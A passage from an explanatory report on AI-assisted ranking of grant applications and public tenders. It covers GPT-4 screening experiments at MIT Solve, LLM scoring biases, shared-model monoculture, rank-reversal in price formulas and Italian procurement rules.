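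Solve normally has two people screen each application independently, and they discuss it only if they disagree. The experiment suggests that this arrangement protects applicants less when both screeners see the same recommendation. If GPT-4 would fail an application on a subjective criterion and each screener fails it at the average rate, both screeners would fail it about 6% of the time with no recommendation, 19% with a recommendation alone, and 31% with a recommendation and an explanation.

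The recommendations influenced experts and non-experts about equally, except that explanations of a "pass" mainly influenced non-experts.

Overruling GPT-4 seemed to take more effort. Lane and colleagues tracked mouse clicks in three of the four sessions. They found that when GPT-4 recommended failing an application on objective grounds and explained why, screeners who clicked more were more likely to overrule it. These screeners may have found errors by reading more closely. But the researchers didn't control how much anyone clicked, so screeners who already disagreed may have clicked more to find evidence for their decision.

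### Did the recommendations improve decisions?

Solve's first screening normally removes about half of all applications, and the screeners without recommendations removed only a third, so more rejections aren't necessarily worse. The researchers therefore also compared the decisions with outside judges' ratings of the same projects.

Their accounts of this comparison differ. In the 2024 paper, screeners with bare recommendations chose better projects than the other two groups. In the abstract of a 2025 conference version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, both groups with AI did better than screeners without it, and explanations increased agreement with GPT-4 without improving quality. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes a newer version in which bare recommendations improved decisions and explained ones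 did not. In all three versions, bare recommendations helped and explanations added no further benefit, but it is less certain whether explained recommendations are better than none.

The newest version also reports that explanations led screeners to reject substantially more applications that an independent expert panel would have advanced. It attributes this to fewer "productive overrides", in which a person correctly overrules the machine. Wright wrongly calls all 228 screeners experienced, but two-thirds were students or recent graduates from outside Solve.

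Two other experiments partly support this account. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding an explanation to AI advice raised the odds of a correct decision by 16%, but made no measurable difference to how often participants overrode incorrect advice (40.0% without an explanation, 37.7% with one). *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) used eye tracking to study how people responded when AI suggested changes to a hospital rota. With explanations, people looked more at the explanation and less at the rota, but they accepted about as many suggestions as they did without them. This is similar to a reviewer reading a page about a proposal instead of the proposal.

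Nobody in the Solve experiment saw a ranked list, so the experiment can't show how much attention evaluators give to low-ranked applications. Its time limit also probably encouraged people to rely on GPT-4. Expert reviewers of research grants have more time, but a reader confirming hundreds of early rejections may not.

### Solve's later pilot

In 2025 Solve began using a tool in its yearly competitions, which drew more than 2,900 applications. The tool estimated each application's chance of passing the first screening and sorted it into "Pass", "Fail" or "To Review". Staff needed to decide only on the applications marked "To Review".

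MIT Solve's *Generative AI for Philanthropic Workflows* estimates that screening everything by hand would have taken over 190 hours, and reports that the tool halved the time. That saved about 95 hours, or two minutes per application. In the experiment, people took as long to decide with GPT-4's help as without it, so the pilot's saving presumably came from staff reading fewer applications rather than reading faster.

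MIT Solve's *Did AI Get It Right?* describes how staff then checked 80 of the tool's automatic decisions and agreed with 70. In eight of the other ten, the tool had passed an application that people failed, which adds some reviewing time but doesn't exclude anyone. In the remaining two, it had failed an application that people passed. On a second look, staff decided that the tool had been right about one. They judged the other to be a real error, but concluded that the application would not have reached the semifinals.

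One clear false rejection is a good result, but the sample is small. If half of the 80 were rejections, the true error rate among them could plausibly be as high as 13%.

The tool's explanations were worse than its decisions. When the tool and a person had both failed an application, staff thought at least one of the tool's reasons was wrong 53% of the time. They considered 63% of its longer written explanations clear and accurate enough to send to applicants, and MIT Solve has decided it isn't ready to send them. Together with the experiment, these results are a reason for caution about giving reviewers AI-written explanations, because the text that most influenced people on subjective criteria may also be the least reliable part of the output.

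MIT Solve is considering stricter thresholds because staff rejected 59% to 73% of the "To Review" applications, depending on the competition. Only 3% of that group reached the semifinals, though that would still be 30 semifinalists in a group of 1,000. Staff also knew that the tool had not passed these applications, which may have made them judge more harshly.

### Two other workflows

Stanford Impact Labs, a Stanford University programme that funds research on social problems, receives more than 70 letters of interest a year. Generalist reviewers (academics, practitioners and staff) normally cut these to a shortlist of about 15, which subject experts then review in depth. In the 2025–26 round, staff built an AI system and ran it alongside the usual process.

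The system uses several AI agents, which are language models that each do one part of a larger task. Some assess a proposal from an academic's or a practitioner's point of view, while others review the literature and look at who else is working on the problem. A final agent receives two proposals with this background, chooses the stronger one and writes down why. Staff ran more than a thousand of these comparisons, roughly 30 per proposal.

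They converted the results into a ranking with Elo ratings, the system used in chess. If proposals A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, A's expected chance of winning is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

After the comparison, A's rating changes by K(S − E_A), where S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K controls how far one result can move a rating. If K is 32 and both proposals are rated 1500, the winner moves to 1516 and the loser to 1484. Beating a much stronger proposal earns more points than beating a weak one.

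Before starting, the staff assessed the risks. They told applicants about the AI and let them opt out, set rules for data security and privacy, and kept people accountable for decisions. The timing of the AI reports may have been an even better safeguard. Reviewers worked through the round as usual, and decision-makers saw the reports only just before they settled the shortlist. They had already formed their views by then, so the reports were less likely to anchor them.

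The reports included points about marginal proposals that the reviewers had missed. Staff also used the reports to find better-matched experts for the next stage and to prepare interview questions. They had not planned either use. Running the system took two days and cost about $200, compared with about $3,000 for the ordinary first review.

Stanford Impact Labs also tested the system on more than 200 applications from the previous four years and found that it identified the eventual winners as well as the generalists had. The test favoured the generalists in one way, because a proposal they had left off the shortlist was unlikely to win. The AI may have had a different advantage, because its literature searches could have found evidence of the grants published after the original decisions.

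Staff noticed that the AI might treat some fields or methods differently, but said they couldn't easily tell whether that was bias or better judgement. They intend to continue to have a person review every proposal.

Yu and Speelman (2025), in *Case Study*, present the Missouri Foundation for Health's project with AI PRIORI as a way to make application review more efficient and fairer, and describe its experiments, tools and data preparation. They start from the premise that a funder's own procedures can work against its goals, for example when it accepts only reviewers with particular credentials or never checks whether its reviewers contradict each other. The second example suggests using software to flag inconsistent scores after reviewers have submitted them. This would avoid most of the problems in this section, because it gives reviewers something to discuss without recommending a winner.

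Solve, Stanford and the Missouri foundation aren't public funders. People probably react to a recommendation much the same way whoever is paying, so the findings about anchoring and explanations should apply to public review too. The workflows are harder to copy. Stanford can promise to read everything because it gets about 70 letters, while a single ERC call can draw thousands of applications. Letting applicants opt out also works only if the funder still has enough reviewers to assess their applications without AI. Public funders may also have to give rejected applicants reasons and a chance to challenge the decision, which a later section covers.

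### Do people correct the right mistakes?

Experiments on other public decisions suggest that people often repeat the machine's errors and add their own. In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked members of the public to predict whether criminal defendants would miss court or be arrested again if released before trial. People who saw an algorithm's risk score predicted less accurately than the algorithm alone. They misjudged both their own accuracy and the algorithm's, and the scores influenced them differently depending on whether the defendant was Black or white.

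A second experiment is closer to grant funding. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (2021), Green and Chen had 2,140 people make simulated decisions about pretrial release or government loans. In the loan setting, the risk score was meant only to improve participants' predictions, but seeing it also made them more cautious about any given level of risk, and they gave out 8.3% less aid as a result. A grant panel that sees a machine score for feasibility could similarly start to give feasibility more weight than the published criteria do.

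Many governments let agencies use a risky algorithm as long as a person oversees it or makes the final decision. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green reviews 41 policies and argues that people mostly can't provide the oversight expected of them, because they don't reliably notice when an algorithm is wrong. He argues that the policies also legitimise flawed tools. Agencies can cite the human check as a reason to adopt a tool, and when something goes wrong, the blame falls on the person who signed off. He wants agencies to show in advance that an algorithm is suitable and that the proposed oversight works.

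People often overrule these systems, but that is compatible with Green's argument, which requires only that they don't overrule them in the right cases. The "la Caixa" readers reinstated many flagged proposals, though none of these is known to have won a grant. Even with explanations, Solve's screeners passed 44.5% of the applications that GPT-4 would have failed on subjective grounds.

The argument is weaker when the tool would be acceptable without human oversight, such as a program that checks whether a required form is missing. A program that judges merit with accuracy like that in the British test needs a vigilant reader to justify its use.

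### Help for less experienced reviewers

Some evidence also suggests that AI advice makes reviewers more consistent, which matters because human reviewers agree so little with one another. In Wagh and Hanna's *The Future of Grant-Making*, two members of the MIT Solve team report that less experienced reviewers made more consistent decisions with GPT-4's help, while experienced ones used it more selectively. MIT Solve's white paper adds that the recommendations brought decisions closer to expert evaluations, and that novices gained most. That would let a funder draw on a wider pool of reviewers.

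The 2024 paper casts doubt on the claim that experienced reviewers were selective, because its experts followed recommendations to reject about as much as everyone else. The recommendations also probably didn't make screeners more consistent on every kind of application. If all the applications in each row of the Solve table had the same chance of passing, seeing the recommendation would raise agreement between two random screeners from about 66% to about 79% on applications GPT-4 recommended passing. On applications it recommended failing for subjective reasons, agreement would fall from 64% to 51%, because the recommendation persuaded only some screeners.

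Human screeners are also biased against unusual projects. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) cites evidence that people associate novelty with impracticality even when they say they want creative ideas, and that they rely more on shortcuts when overloaded. AI could reduce the overload, but the 2025 version of the Solve study warns that explanations may lead screeners to reject more unconventional projects with high potential. The same advice that helps novices agree with experts could therefore make this bias worse.

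## Whom does machine ranking favour, and can it be gamed?

Machine scores contain two kinds of error, and averaging removes only one of them. Random error raises an application's score on one run and lowers it on the next, so it shrinks as a funder averages more runs. Systematic error, or bias, moves the same kind of application in the same direction every time. For an application of quality q, the average of k runs is

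average score = q + b + e

where b is the bias and e is the random part, with a typical size of σ/√k if single runs vary by σ. Ten runs cut the random part to about a third of its original size and leave b unchanged.

Even a small bias in scoring can greatly reduce a group's chance of funding. Suppose a model marks down one small group of applicants by 0.2 standard deviations, although their applications are as good as everyone else's. If the funder supports the top 20% of applications, only about 15% of the group's applications will be funded. If it supports the top 5%, the group's success rate will be about 3.3%, roughly a third lower than it should be.

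Human reviewers are biased too, but their biases partly cancel out when they differ. Biases that most reviewers share don't cancel out, and neither do the biases of a single model that scores every application in a call.

Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?*, defines bias as a systematic deviation from the correct score, which could be the average score from a large group of experts. This definition is practical, but a model that copies the experts' prejudices would count as unbiased.

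### Learning from past awards

A classifier trained on earlier rounds learns whatever best predicts the earlier panels' scores. If those panels undervalued some kind of project, the classifier does better on the usual tests by undervaluing it too. Measuring recall on past rounds can't reveal the problem, because the test treats the panels' decisions as correct.

Removing applicants' names may not solve this. In 1997, Wennerås and Wold studied gender bias in the 1994 Swedish fellowship applications. As Sandström and Thelwall recount, women had to be substantially more productive than men to get comparable scores. A classifier trained on those scores without names could still learn to mark down topics that women proposed more often.

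This concern is based on how such systems work, and nobody seems to have demonstrated the problem in a grant classifier. The "la Caixa" Foundation found no gender bias in its past selections, but it checked the human decisions, not the software's flags. There is slightly more evidence that classifiers can put unconventional work at a disadvantage. The two winners that the foundation's trial would have lost both looked unlike its usual projects, and a classifier has few successful examples of such projects to learn from.

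### Topic, style and prestige

A general language model can score some kinds of research higher than others even though it hasn't been trained on the funder's awards. Thelwall had two models score 73,489 articles from 15 life and health sciences journals, five times each, and looked for words more common in the higher-scoring half. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B tended to score articles about viruses, genes and cells higher than those about patients, students and surveys. "Questionnaire" appeared in 5.3% of the lower-scoring half and 1.8% of the higher-scoring half.

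The virus papers may simply have been better, so Thelwall also compared the two models' scores on the same articles. If neither model had a topic bias, the gap between their scores would not depend on the topic. The gap did vary by topic, with Gemma 3 27B scoring machine-learning research relatively high, so at least one of the models must be biased. Gemma did best in the British and Swedish grant tests.

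The strongest pattern was in writing style. The word "we" appeared in 55.5% of the higher-scoring half and 39.1% of the lower-scoring half. First-person writing also went with higher scores from human experts in Britain's 2021 national research assessment. Thelwall also cites evidence that language models may give higher scores to more predictable text. That would put unusual projects at a disadvantage, because their descriptions are harder to predict.

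Prestige is another possible source of bias. Howell, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Prestige over merit*, gave GPT-4o-mini ten research papers under invented author names and varied the affiliation between Harvard, Stanford and two much less prestigious universities in the same states. Papers with the less prestigious affiliations got lower quality scores in every field. The effects on recommendations to reject were smaller and mostly disappeared after correction for the number of tests. *Justice in Judgment* (2025) cites several other studies with similar results for journal and conference papers.

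Removing names may not hide who wrote a paper. Before Howell and colleagues altered the titles and abstracts, the model could correctly identify who wrote six of the ten papers. Grant proposals are confidential, so a model is less likely to recognise them, but many funders also have to judge whether the team can do the work, which is difficult without knowing who is on it.

### When readiness counts as merit

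Trattner and LaRosa imagine a researcher who wants to study how AI-driven news systems serve a language with few speakers. There is no dataset, no agreed measure of success and no news organisation ready to take part, so the researcher might spend the first year putting these in place. A rival proposes to study an English-language system and already has data, measures and preliminary results. A panel could reasonably call the second project more feasible. But if panels always do so, the lack of earlier research on the small language will keep it poorly studied.

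Their example concerns human panels, but they think AI could worsen the problem indirectly. When every proposal is well written, reviewers may rely more on preliminary data and established partnerships, which partly reflect earlier funding. Rees and Wilsdon's proposal to give more weight to researchers' track records raises the same concern, though they suggest ring-fenced money as a protection. Trattner and LaRosa would add small preparation grants, judged by how much uncertainty they resolve.

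A machine ranking could have the same effect directly. If past winners tended to mention existing data, a classifier trained on those awards would learn that pattern. It is less clear that a general language model would favour readiness, and one experiment gives some reason to doubt it.

### Which faults do language models notice?

Thorne, James and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations*, introduced known faults into real proposals and checked whether a language model criticised them. They used six computer science proposals to EPSRC, all from one university, and 42 kinds of fault in six groups. The reviewing model was GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model that can run offline. They tried it in three set-ups:

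1. In a single pass, the model read the whole proposal and wrote one review.
2. Section by section, it reviewed four groups of related sections separately.
3. In a "council", it played five reviewers with different priorities, such as a cost analyst and a methodological sceptic. They ranked one another's reviews, and a chair combined them.

Three other models then judged by majority vote whether each review had criticised the fault. The table gives detection rates calculated from the published counts, counting a partial detection as half.

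| Faults | Example | Single pass | By section | Council |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit with the call | The call's aims changed | 36% | 53% | 32% |
| Funding | Budget inflated | 27% | 39% | 31% |
| Timeline | Tasks squeezed into too little time | 21% | 27% | 14% |
| Impact | Key partners replaced by irrelevant ones | 5% | 32% | 4% |
| Competence | Key staff removed | 9% | 13% | 9% |
| Clarity | Methods made vague | 1% | 15% | 3% |

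Overall, the reviews caught only 21% of the faults. Reviewing by section caught the most, at 29%. The council and the single pass each caught 17%, although the council was much more expensive. Section-by-section scores were also more reliable. About half of their variation reflected real differences between proposal versions, compared with 14% for the single pass and 11% for the council.

Some of that advantage may come from harshness, because a reviewer who criticises more things will find more of the planted faults by chance. The section-by-section scores were about 1.2 points lower on the six-point scale, and 48% of the claims in those reviews were negative, compared with 17% in human reviews.

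The model detected faults in fit most often, but this category is the least relevant to judging proposals, because Thorne and colleagues created these faults by altering the call documents, not the proposals. They suspect that the model was trained on many such documents and so could detect unusual ones. Without this category, the overall detection rate falls to about 18%.

Clarity was among the human reviewers' most common concerns, but the model's reviews almost never raised it, and no set-up caught an unexplained acronym. Thorne and colleagues attribute this to language models' tendency to fill gaps from context. If the scores follow the same pattern, whether a proposal is vague or careful makes little difference to its score, which favours applicants who haven't worked out the details.

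The low rate for competence weakens the fear about readiness, at least for this model, since it rarely flagged a problem when key staff were removed. It could still reward a strong team without criticising a weak one. The model also raised detailed compliance points, such as data governance, that experienced reviewers considered too minor for a panel. That could help applicants whose universities have specialist staff to write those sections.

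These results come from six proposals and one family of models. Thorne and colleagues also don't report how many of the same faults human reviewers would have caught, so the study can't show that people would have done better.

### When funders share a model

A rejected applicant can usually try another funder, whose reviewers may see the project differently. That second chance is worth much less if both funders use the same model. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that sharing an algorithm can also make decisions worse overall, even when the algorithm is more accurate than the people it replaces.

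In one model, two employers each hire one person from the same pool. Each can use its own human ranking or an algorithm available to both, and they hire in random order. Under two fairly mild conditions, there is always some level of accuracy, higher than the humans', at which each employer does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, but the two together hire worse people than if both had kept their human rankings.

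The same thing can happen with grants. Suppose two funders each have one grant left, and the pool contains one outstanding project among ordinary ones. Each funder's own panel has an independent 50% chance of ranking that project first, while a program shared by both funders has a 70% chance. Any ranking that doesn't put the project first puts it too low to get either grant.

| Method | Funder 1 gets the project | Funder 2 gets the project | Either funder gets it |
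|---|---|---|---|
| Both use their own panels | 37.5% | 37.5% | 75% |
| Funder 1 uses the program, funder 2 a panel | 52.5% | 32.5% | 85% |
| Both use the program | 35% | 35% | 70% |

If funder 2 uses a panel, funder 1 does better with the program (52.5% instead of 37.5%). If funder 2 uses the program, funder 1 still does better with it (35% instead of 32.5%). The same is true for funder 2, so both adopt the program, and the project's chance of any funding falls from 75% with two panels to 70%. In the other 30% of cases, both funders reject the project because of the same mistake. The best arrangement is for one funder to use the program and the other a panel, because the panel can catch what the program misses.

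The loss depends on the accuracy rates assumed. If the program were right 80% of the time, sharing it would give better results than using two panels. Public funders also don't compete for projects quite as employers compete for staff, and they could agree to use different methods. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss in a similar hiring market and concludes that a shared algorithm doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. It doesn't establish how large the loss can be in other models of shared algorithms. Even when the overall loss is small, it can be severe for applicants who are rejected everywhere.

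Applicants have some protection against being rejected everywhere if funders use different tools. In the Indian comparison by Nagarajappa and colleagues, the language model rejected 75% of the proposals, so two funders using it in exactly the same way would have rejected the same 75%. If one had used the keyword method instead, the share rejected by both would have been 52%. Many of those proposals were outside the call's scope, but the two methods disagreed on a third of all the proposals.

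A shared model would also spread its supplier's preferences. Thelwall and colleagues warn that commercial models can reflect their creators' political priorities, which might affect research on sensitive subjects such as gender identity.

### How applicants adapt

Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact*, estimated how much AI-written text appears in American grant applications. They used about 5,700 confidential submissions, both successful and unsuccessful, from two universities to the NIH and the National Science Foundation (NSF), and the abstracts of 131,000 public awards. To recognise AI text, they had a model rewrite abstracts from 2021, before ChatGPT, and recorded which words became more or less common.

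AI use rose sharply from 2023. Applications fell into two groups, one with almost no AI text and one with AI text in roughly 10–15% of the abstract's sentences. Comparing each applicant's own proposals with one another rules out the explanation that AI users are simply different people. In these comparisons, proposals with more AI text were closer to what the agency had funded the year before. Moving from low to high AI use was associated with a success rate about 4 percentage points higher at the NIH, but had no clear link with success at the NSF.

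Times Higher Education's *Large language models reduce originality of research proposals* (2026) reported this as a loss of originality caused by AI, a stronger claim than the study makes. Qian and colleagues found that having a model rewrite old abstracts barely changed their distance from funded work, so the convergence probably isn't just in the wording. But the study can't rule out that researchers use AI more for projects that were already safe. The link with success also arose under the agencies' ordinary peer review, so it isn't evidence of what a machine scorer would rate highly.

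Machine scorers might favour AI-written text over human-written text. In a simulation of peer review, *LLM-REVal* (2025) found that AI reviewers preferred the AI-written paper in 66% of pairs and the human-written one in 26%. They accepted 78% of the AI-written papers and 49% of the human-written ones. If AI grant scorers behave the same way, applicants who write their own proposals will be at a disadvantage.

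If a funder uses a public model and publishes its criteria, applicants can estimate their score before submitting and revise until it stops rising. Applicants have always written for their reviewers, but they couldn't get a reviewer's score in advance. Small gains would matter because machine scores cluster tightly. In the British engineering call with 524 proposals, an extra 0.1 points on Gemma's scale would have moved an average proposal up by about 70 places. Nobody seems to have measured how much applicants can raise their scores this way without improving the research.

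Honest applicants could also lose out. Howell and colleagues cite evidence that AI reviewers can penalise authors for disclosing limitations, and grant forms often ask applicants to identify their projects' risks. They also note that researchers have documented attempts to manipulate AI reviewers through the submitted document.

In RoRI's *AI agents pose existential threat to research funding*, Wilsdon and Rees expect AI to raise the quality of the weakest proposals without improving the best ones. Reviewers would then find it harder to tell proposals apart. Suppose a single review has a reliability of 0.24, and AI halves the real variance between applications while reviewers' noise stays the same. The reliability of three averaged reviews would fall from 0.49 to 0.32. Wilsdon and Rees also warn that AI reviewers may judge AI-written proposals after training on the same data. A high score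 would then be weak evidence of the quality of an applicant's ideas.

### Using machine scores to find human bias

The evidence that language models favour particular topics, prestigious universities or AI-written text comes from journal and conference papers. For grants, researchers have measured which faults a model misses and, in India, a model's tendency to exclude too many proposals. The British and Swedish comparisons report how well machine and expert scores correlate, but not whether the models favoured applicants based on gender, institution or how unusual their project was. Such bias is plausible in grant scoring, but no one has yet measured it.

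Machine scores could also help to expose bias in human review. Thelwall and colleagues suggest using them as a second opinion. A funder could take proposals that a model had scored alike with the names removed, and check whether reviewers gave lower scores to those from women or from less prestigious universities. A consistent gap would be worth investigating, but it wouldn't prove that the reviewers were biased, because they may have had relevant information about the applicants that the model lacked. If the model had the same bias as the reviewers, there might be no gap.

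The Swedish data would be an obvious place to try this, but Sandström and Thelwall don't report a comparison by gender. The sample might be too small anyway. Even if the 142 applications were split evenly between men and women, a gap of 0.3 standard deviations could easily be due to chance.

Software can also examine the reviews. *Gender and Discipline Shape Length, Content and Tone of Grant Peer Review* (2025) analyses how written reviews vary with the gender of applicants and reviewers. A funder can run such an analysis after a round has closed, so that it doesn't affect anyone's ranking.

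## How are bids for public contracts ranked, and where does AI enter?

A public buyer ranks bids much as a funder ranks grant applications, except that price usually counts towards the total score. The buyer must also follow its published scoring method, which limits how it can use AI.

### From award criteria to a total

In the EU, the main rules are in Directive 2014/24/EU. Article 67 requires authorities to choose the "most economically advantageous tender". They identify it from price or cost, and can include quality by assessing the best price-quality ratio. Unless price alone decides, they must publish the weight of each criterion, as a figure or a range. If they have objective reasons for not setting weights, they can list the criteria in decreasing order of importance. They must also check that a bid meets the published requirements and that they have no grounds for excluding the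 bidder.

Britain's *Procurement Act 2023* has similar rules. The authority must describe how it will assess bids against each criterion, say whether failing one disqualifies a bidder, and indicate how much each criterion matters. Publishing this helps the authority treat bidders equally, because they all prepare their bids under the same rules.

Evaluators then mark the quality criteria. The British government's *Bid Evaluation guidance note* (2021) covers how many evaluators to use and how to moderate their marks into a consensus score. As with grants, a consensus score can hide disagreement.

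The buyer must also give reasons. According to Procurement Pathway's *Procurement Act 2023*, an official British guide, an authority that has run a competition must provide an "assessment summary" that lets bidders understand why they won or lost. It does this before publishing the contract award notice, which starts a mandatory pause before the contract can be signed. Britain's Government Commercial Agency tells buyers to record how they considered the award criteria, how they applied the scoring method, and the reasons for each evaluator's decision. A classifier like the one at "la Caixa", which has no criteria, couldn't supply such a record, even if its predictions were accurate.

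Price needs a different treatment because it has to become points before the buyer can add it to the quality marks. A common formula gives the cheapest bid all the points for price and reduces the others in proportion:

price points = maximum points × lowest price ÷ bidder's own price

The Georgia Department of Administrative Services' *RFP Cost Scoring* gives this as the general rule for the US state's agencies. In *Supplier selection with rank reversal in public tenders*, Schotanus, van den Engh and colleagues (2021) found it in 162 of the 303 Dutch tenders they collected.

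### How a losing bid can change the winner

Suppose price is worth up to 60 points and quality up to 40. Bidder A offers a price of 100 and earns 32 points for quality, while B offers 120 and earns 40. A then wins by 92 to 90. But if a third bidder, C, offers a price of 50 and earns no quality points, B wins instead.

| Bidder | Price | Quality points | Price points without C | Total without C | Price points with C | Total with C |
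|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 32 | 60 | 92 | 30 | 62 |
| B | 120 | 40 | 50 | 90 | 25 | 65 |
| C | 50 | 0 | | | 60 | 60 |

A and B have not changed their bids, and C comes last. But C's low price halves the price points of both A and B, so A's lead over B on price falls from 10 points to 5, while B's lead over A on quality stays at 8.

C doesn't have to bid as low as 50 to have this effect. If L is the lowest price in the competition, A beats B when

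60 × L × (1/100 − 1/120) > 8

which simplifies to L > 80. Any bid below 80 therefore puts B ahead of A, and B gets the contract unless the cheap bidder has enough quality points to win it.

*Random Effects of Scoring Price in a Tender Evaluation* (2015), a note from the London barristers' chambers Monckton Chambers, works through a similar reversal with four bidders. It points out that the bidder who loses out may then argue that the cheapest bid shouldn't count because it was abnormally low or missed a quality threshold. In the example here, A would have good reason to contest C's bid even though C wouldn't win.

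The reversal is called a ranking paradox or rank reversal. Stilger, Siderius and Van Raaij (2017), in *A Comparative Study of Formulas for Choosing the Economically Most Advantageous Tender*, tested 22 formulas on 315 real tenders with at least three bids. With the formula above, removing the winner changed which of the remaining bids came first in 1.9% of cases, while removing a losing bid changed the winner in 0.07%. They consider the practical risk very low because buyers rarely remove a bid after announcing the ranking.

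Schotanus and colleagues also tested whether an extra losing bid could have changed the winner in 211 tenders with a formula that depends on rivals' prices. They found a price at which it could in 19% of tenders without a quality threshold and 8% of those with one. These percentages measure how many tenders were vulnerable, not how many went to a different bidder. The hypothetical bids were on average 42% cheaper than the lowest real one, and a buyer might have questioned many of them. But a bidder doesn't know who else will compete, so the vulnerability is still a reason to avoid the formula.

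It also lets bidders cheat. Stilger and colleagues note that a company could submit a bid it doesn't expect to win, just to change the scores in favour of a friendly competitor.

Courts haven't necessarily treated the paradox as unlawful. In a Dutch case that Stilger and colleagues describe, a municipality rejected the winning supplier after its first delivery lacked a promised feature. It then reapplied the formula to the two remaining bids, and the supplier originally in third place overtook the one in second. The second-placed supplier sued and lost, because all the suppliers had known the method. The appeal court also accepted the method but found that the municipality hadn't made clear enough what it would do if a supplier dropped out.

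Schotanus and colleagues argue that such formulas conflict with transparency and equal treatment, and that buyers should use them only in exceptional cases, if at all. Portugal prohibits them in public procurement, while South Africa requires one for scoring price when other criteria also count. The obvious alternative is an absolute formula, in which a bidder's points depend only on its own bid. For example, the buyer could publish a rule that each quality point is worth 3 in price. B's eight extra points would then justify paying up to 24 more than for A. Since B costs only 20 more, it would win whether or not C bid.

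That requires the buyer to decide in advance what quality is worth, which is difficult but useful. The relative formula lets the buyer avoid this decision, but the value it implies for quality can be odd. In an example from Stilger and colleagues, four offers for office printers get the same total score at prices of €180,000, €210,000, €252,000 and €315,000. Each offer meets one more of three equally weighted quality requirements than the last. The first requirement is therefore worth €30,000 to the buyer, the second €42,000 and the third €63,000, which a bidder could not have learned from the published weights.

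### What changes when software does the scoring

Software that applies the published formula to A, B and C gets 62, 65 and 60, the same scores a person would calculate by hand. More accurate quality marks wouldn't prevent the reversal, because the marks in this example are already correct. A program that adjusted the result in A's favour would depart from the rules under which everyone had bid.

The buyer should fix the problem before publishing the method. *Guidance on Assessing Competitive Tenders* (2024), which the British government issued for the new Act, warns about relative scoring and advises buyers to test their method on different scenarios. Ordinary software is well suited to this testing, and no language model is needed. A short script can try thousands of combinations of price and quality and report when a losing bid changes the winner.

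A language model could affect the ranking in a new way through its quality marks. In the British grant test, Gemma's scores varied only about a third as much as human reviewers' scores. If a model compressed the marks for bids by the same amount, B's lead on quality would shrink from 8 points to about 3. A would then win with or without C, because its lead on price is 5 points with C and 10 without. Price would have much more influence on the result than with human marks, even though the published weights would still be 60 and 40.

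A buyer could stretch the model's marks to restore the usual spread. But if it did so by comparing the bids with one another, a losing bid could affect the quality marks as well as the price points. It would be safer to fix the adjustment beforehand, using human-marked bids from earlier tenders.

Human marks are also imprecise, so A's original two-point lead is as weak a sign of merit as a narrow lead in a grant ranking. The total is no more certain than the quality marks, even though the price points look exact.

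Pairwise comparison suits public tenders less well than marking each criterion separately, because the buyer couldn't easily show that the published weights had determined the model's choices.

### Announced plans and documented uses

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella, a virtual assistant from the government's online services portal, as a minister responsible for public procurement. He promised it would help make tenders free of corruption. The appointment isn't evidence that the software has evaluated any bids. If it does evaluate them, it will need award criteria and a scoring method, like any other evaluator.

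ALICE, which Brazilian government auditors have used for years, has a narrower purpose. It scans tender notices and related documents for signs of irregularities and alerts auditors, who decide whether to investigate. It doesn't rank bidders. A false alarm wastes some of an auditor's time, and a missed problem leaves the auditor no worse off than without the software, unless the lack of an alert makes them less careful.

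In slides for a June 2025 meeting in Rome, De Marco (2025) says Italy's provinces were automating three parts of the tender process: drafting the tender notice, handling expressions of interest, and opening the bids. The AI makes a proposal, and a person checks, corrects or approves it before anyone uses it. None of the three involves scoring the quality of a bid. The slides describe work in progress, so they don't show how well the system performs.

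There is much less public evidence of authorities using AI to mark the quality of bids than there is for grants. None of these cases is a procurement trial like the "la Caixa" one, with a published count of how many good bids the software would have rejected, so it is hard to say how closely AI marks would match a tender panel's.

Other tasks may look administrative but can still affect who wins. Checking for a missing form is simple, but software that wrongly marks a bid as non-compliant can eliminate the bidder before anyone considers quality. A summary can leave out the qualification that makes a promise worthless. If AI drafts evaluators' notes, those notes may become the official reasons for the award. The Croatian grant committee suspected that reviewers had used AI to justify scores they had already chosen. That suspicion would be at least as serious in a tender, where a losing bidder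 may rely on the written reasons to decide whether to sue.

Bidders can also make claims that the text of a bid doesn't prove. Article 67 requires authorities to check the accuracy of bidders' information and evidence when in doubt. A language model that reads only the bid can detect that two promised delivery dates conflict, but it can't verify that the company owns the lorries listed in the bid.

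### Italy's Article 30

Italy has gone further than most countries in writing automation into its procurement law. Its 2023 code requires authorities to handle contracts digitally throughout their life cycle, as the national anti-corruption authority, ANAC, sets out in *Newsletter n. 7/2023* (2023). Under Article 30, authorities must also automate their activities where possible to become more efficient, including with AI and blockchain, a shared digital record that is hard to alter (Piantedosi, 2025).

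Automated decisions must follow three principles:

1. Bidders have a right to know that an automated process affects them, and to receive meaningful information about its logic.
2. The algorithm can't be the only decision-maker. A person must be able to check, validate or overturn its decision.
3. The authority must take measures to prevent the algorithm from discriminating between bidders.

The article also covers how authorities buy such systems. They must secure access to the source code and documentation, include maintenance terms that let them correct errors, and publish a list of the automated tools they use. Source code wouldn't explain much about a large language model, whose behaviour depends mainly on billions of learned numbers. Records of the prompt, the model version and the marks it gave would probably help a losing bidder more.

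The second principle may be weaker than it seems, because a panel that spends two minutes on each bid could satisfy it on paper without meaningfully reviewing the bids.

The definition of an automated decision also matters. Benelli (2025) quotes judgment 4857/2025 of the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, which distinguishes algorithmic decisions from algorithms that merely support decisions left strictly to people. The judgment treats such support as an ordinary use of computers in administration. This seems sensible for a program that adds up marks, but an authority could describe almost any scoring tool as support, as long as an official signs the result.

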